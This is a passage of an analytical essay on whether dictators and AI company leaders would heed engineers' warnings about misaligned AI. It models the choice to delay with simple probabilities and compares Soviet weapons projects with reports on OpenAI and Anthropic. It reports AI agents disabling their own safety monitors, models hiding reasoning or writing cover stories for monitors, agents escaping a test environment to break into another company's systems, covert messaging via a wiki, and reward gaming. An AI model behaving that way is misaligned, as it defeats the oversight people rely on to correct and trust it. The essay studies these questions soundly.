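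The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Kikoin could tell Beria exactly how far his uranium fell short, but a ruler who received a report like this one about AI agents could not be sure what to do. If the agents were overzealous, his engineers could write clearer instructions and keep using the agents. If they were evading supervision, he should probably stop using them.

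Some of the evidence may also be getting less reliable. Researchers have long looked for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unnamed people who know the companies' strongest unreleased models say some of these models hide their reasoning entirely or write a cover story for the people monitoring them.

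### When a ruler would delay

Even if an engineer decides that he is safer reporting the problem than hiding it, the ruler may not act on the report. Let p be the probability the ruler gives to his AI being dangerously misaligned, L the loss he would suffer if it is and he carries on, and C the cost of delaying the project to fix it. He delays if

p × L > C

If L is 100 and C is 10, the ruler delays when p is above 0.1. A rival who would overtake him during the delay might raise C to 40, and then he delays only when p is above 0.4. A ruler who thinks his AI has a one-in-four chance of being misaligned would therefore delay if he had no rival and go ahead if he had one. These numbers are invented, but raising C raises the threshold for delay whatever the numbers are.

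The condition assumes that a delay would remove the danger. If the engineers have only an even chance of fixing the problem, the benefit of waiting halves, and the two thresholds rise to 0.2 and 0.8. If their chance is below 40 per cent and C is 40, the ruler should carry on even if he is certain that the AI is misaligned. This matters because, according to Mills, researchers have not found technical ways to control the most advanced models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say that companies should stop training new models altogether. A ruler could also stop for good, but he would lose far more than he would from a delay, and a rival's AI would be no safer.

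The value of p depends on how well the AI does in tests and on what the ruler knows about them. Suppose a ruler starts with p at 30 per cent, and his AI then passes a test that catches nine out of ten misaligned systems and never fails a sound one. Out of 100 such systems, 70 would be sound and would pass, and three of the 30 misaligned ones would also pass. The chance that his AI is misaligned is now 3 in 73, or about 4 per cent, so he goes ahead even if he would lose only 10 by delaying.

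Suppose the engineers now train the AI on cases like those in the test, so that the test catches only one misaligned system in ten. Then 27 misaligned systems pass along with the 70 sound ones, and the chance that a system that passes is misaligned is 27 in 97, or about 28 per cent. If C is 10, the ruler should delay. But unless somebody explains the training to him, he will still believe the chance is 4 per cent, and the engineers will have misled him even though every result they gave him was accurate.

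### Reasons to listen

A dictator has more to lose from a disloyal AI than from most of the dangers engineers have reported to rulers. When Khrushchev resumed nuclear tests in 1961, the fallout would mostly harm strangers, many of them not yet born. A misaligned AI that helped run a dictator's police and army could remove the dictator himself. If this threat raised L from 100 to 400, a ruler with a close rival would again delay at a p of just over 0.1.

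Rulers also don't need to understand machine learning to worry about betrayal. An engineer can tell the ruler that the machine may not obey him, which is much easier to grasp than a positive void coefficient. A ruler who sees plots everywhere might initially put the probability that his AI is misaligned at 60 per cent. If the AI then passed the test that catches nine misaligned systems in ten, the probability would still be 13 per cent, high enough for him to accept a short delay.

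But he could also suspect the engineers. They built the AI, so they would be the first people he suspected of making it disobedient, and a rival could easily turn an honest report into an accusation of sabotage. The police held Korolev responsible for failures at the test stands in 1938. So a ruler's fear of a disobedient AI can make it more dangerous to report misalignment, even though it also makes him want those reports.

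Visible misbehaviour also makes an AI harder to use. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of the training for its most advanced models for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, monitor them more closely and strengthen its alignment training.

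Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath about the pause. Altman said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down. A larger training run for a later model was still on hold. OpenAI had strong rivals at the time, so this is evidence that a leader can accept a delay despite competition. But everyone had heard about the break-in by then, and two weeks is a short delay.

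An authoritarian ruler could also order every laboratory in his country to stop at once, so that none gained on the others. Only foreign rivals would remain, and if they agreed to stop too, C might fall to almost nothing. tetraspace thinks that a worldwide halt to research on superintelligence would need the Chinese Communist Party's support, and that insisting on a future without authoritarians would alienate the party.

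### Reasons not to listen

The usual remedy for misalignment is to wait, and the engineers may not know how long. Beria gave Kikoin three months, and Zhou accepted a lower yield for the first hydrogen bomb, but each could see what he would get in return. An AI engineer might have to ask for a year to study a system that already does everything the ruler wants, and might then ask for another. A ruler could reasonably suspect that an engineer who keeps asking for more time is protecting his own job.

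A ruler may also come to need his experts less. In most of the cases where leaders tolerated bad news, they could hardly have replaced the people who brought it. But AI is now taking over some of the work of AI researchers. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the recent increase in the company's pace.

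That does not mean the researchers were dispensable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, yet METR thought the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster pace. But a ruler tired of a gloomy expert might not look closely at such figures and might ask the AI to do the expert's job, including judging whether the AI itself was safe.

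A ruler could ask a second AI to check the first, much as the Soviet bomb project gave the same task to two teams. This might help if different people had trained the two systems on different data. If both came from the same laboratory, they could easily share a fault, and each might then approve the other's work.

A ruler might also use "misaligned" to mean that an AI does not do what its owner wants. By that standard, an AI that refused to draw up a list of journalists to arrest would be misaligned, though its developers might think it was behaving well. tetraspace mentions a dispute of this kind in the United States, over whether Anthropic could forbid the military to use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

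If reports of misalignment mostly concern disobedience, engineers will be quite safe making them. Chinese developers already have to measure how often their models refuse politically forbidden questions, so an engineer who reports a low refusal rate is only doing his job. It would be harder to report that a perfectly obedient model hides its reasoning, because the ruler has no complaint about the model.

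Training for obedience could even turn an AI model into a yes-man. Companies train models partly by rewarding answers that score well, and Mills notes that more capable models get better at "gaming" these rewards. If the reward were the ruler's approval, the model might learn to tell him what he liked to hear, and he would have no reason to see this as a fault.

### When visible faults get fixed and hidden ones remain

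A ruler might hear only some of the bad news about his AI. He would hear that it had insulted a foreign minister or deleted a ministry's files, because other people would notice, and he would want the problem fixed. But he might never hear that it behaved differently when it seemed to be unobserved.

If an AI has 100 faults and tests detect only 60 of them, engineers who repair 54 of those will leave 46 faults, 40 of them hidden. The tests will show that nine-tenths of the faults are gone, although almost half remain. The result is worse if some of the repairs only teach the AI to hide a fault. If half of the 54 do this, the AI will still have 73 faults, but the tests will still detect only six.

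A ruler in this position would have good reason to think his engineers were candid. They would have brought him dozens of problems and solved most of them, and he would have punished nobody. The safety record of RBMK reactors likewise improved with every year they ran without showing the flaw in their control rods.

Kutasov and colleagues' results are evidence that this outcome is avoidable. Their other audits, which used situations unlike those in training, showed them that their first method had failed. A ruler could do the same by having a separate group write tests and keep them secret from the people who train the AI. Those tests would be closer to decisive, though they could still miss faults that appear only when an AI has real power.

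The group would also have to be free to say that the AI was not ready. If its leader owed his job to the head of the AI project, he would have reason to reach the findings his patron wanted. Unlike a failed rocket launch, a failed audit can stay secret. Two or three people could agree to call the audit flawed and write another that the AI would pass.

Outsiders can find some hidden faults in a model that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. A ruler is unlikely to give outsiders the same access to a system that helps run his army.

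### Bad news inside American AI companies

Engineers at American AI companies do not risk prison for bringing bad news. They can resign, find another job and talk to reporters, so comparing them with engineers who work for a dictator gives some idea of how much of the problem comes from dictatorship.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models, in which it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with a private version that Anthropic showed METR. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

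In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

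The public report mildly understated how fast Anthropic might be moving. It left out a doubt that the private version contained, the one that would have worried readers most. This was less serious than the report to Saddam, which made a few grams look like a few kilograms. The doubt was about the speed of research, not misalignment, but faster research leaves less time to discover that a model is misaligned.

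Anthropic gave METR about eleven weeks of access to its internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. If so, competition discourages candour as well as delay, because details that would convince an outsider may also help a rival.

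Another review dealt with misalignment directly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto their review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. Mowshowitz was sceptical of these risk reports at first but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose.

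OpenAI's record is also uneven. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said nothing for weeks about its agents secretly using the site as a message board. OpenAI also failed to act on several signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in, including a monitoring tool's alert on 27 June, described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Because the alert was automated, no employee had to risk their career to raise it, but the break-in still happened. OpenAI admitted its failure to act in a technical report the following month.

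Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Employees who knew these models feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several people at leading AI companies thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

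Two dozen sources is a lot for one news story, but people who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than colleagues who don't, so it is hard to know how common these fears are. The executives had also heard at least some of the bad news. Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe".

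So a leader who is not a dictator can also hear that his AI is dangerous, say so in public and still go on building it, because he would fall behind his competitors if he stopped alone. He may also bear less of the loss than a dictator would. Suppose a misaligned AI would do damage of 100, of which 20 would fall on the company that made it. An executive who counted only the company's share would accept a delay that would lose it 10 only if the probability of misalignment, p, was above 0.5. A dictator whose own rule was at stake, and who therefore counted the full 100, would accept a delay with the same loss if p was just over 0.1.

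The dictator is less likely to hear the warning. An American researcher whose managers ignore him can take his worries to a newspaper or to METR, and Congress can demand documents that a company wants to withhold. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's assessment without the cuts. In the Soviet Union, only Stalin could have demanded to see what Beria had left out of his memoranda, and he would first have had to suspect that something was missing.
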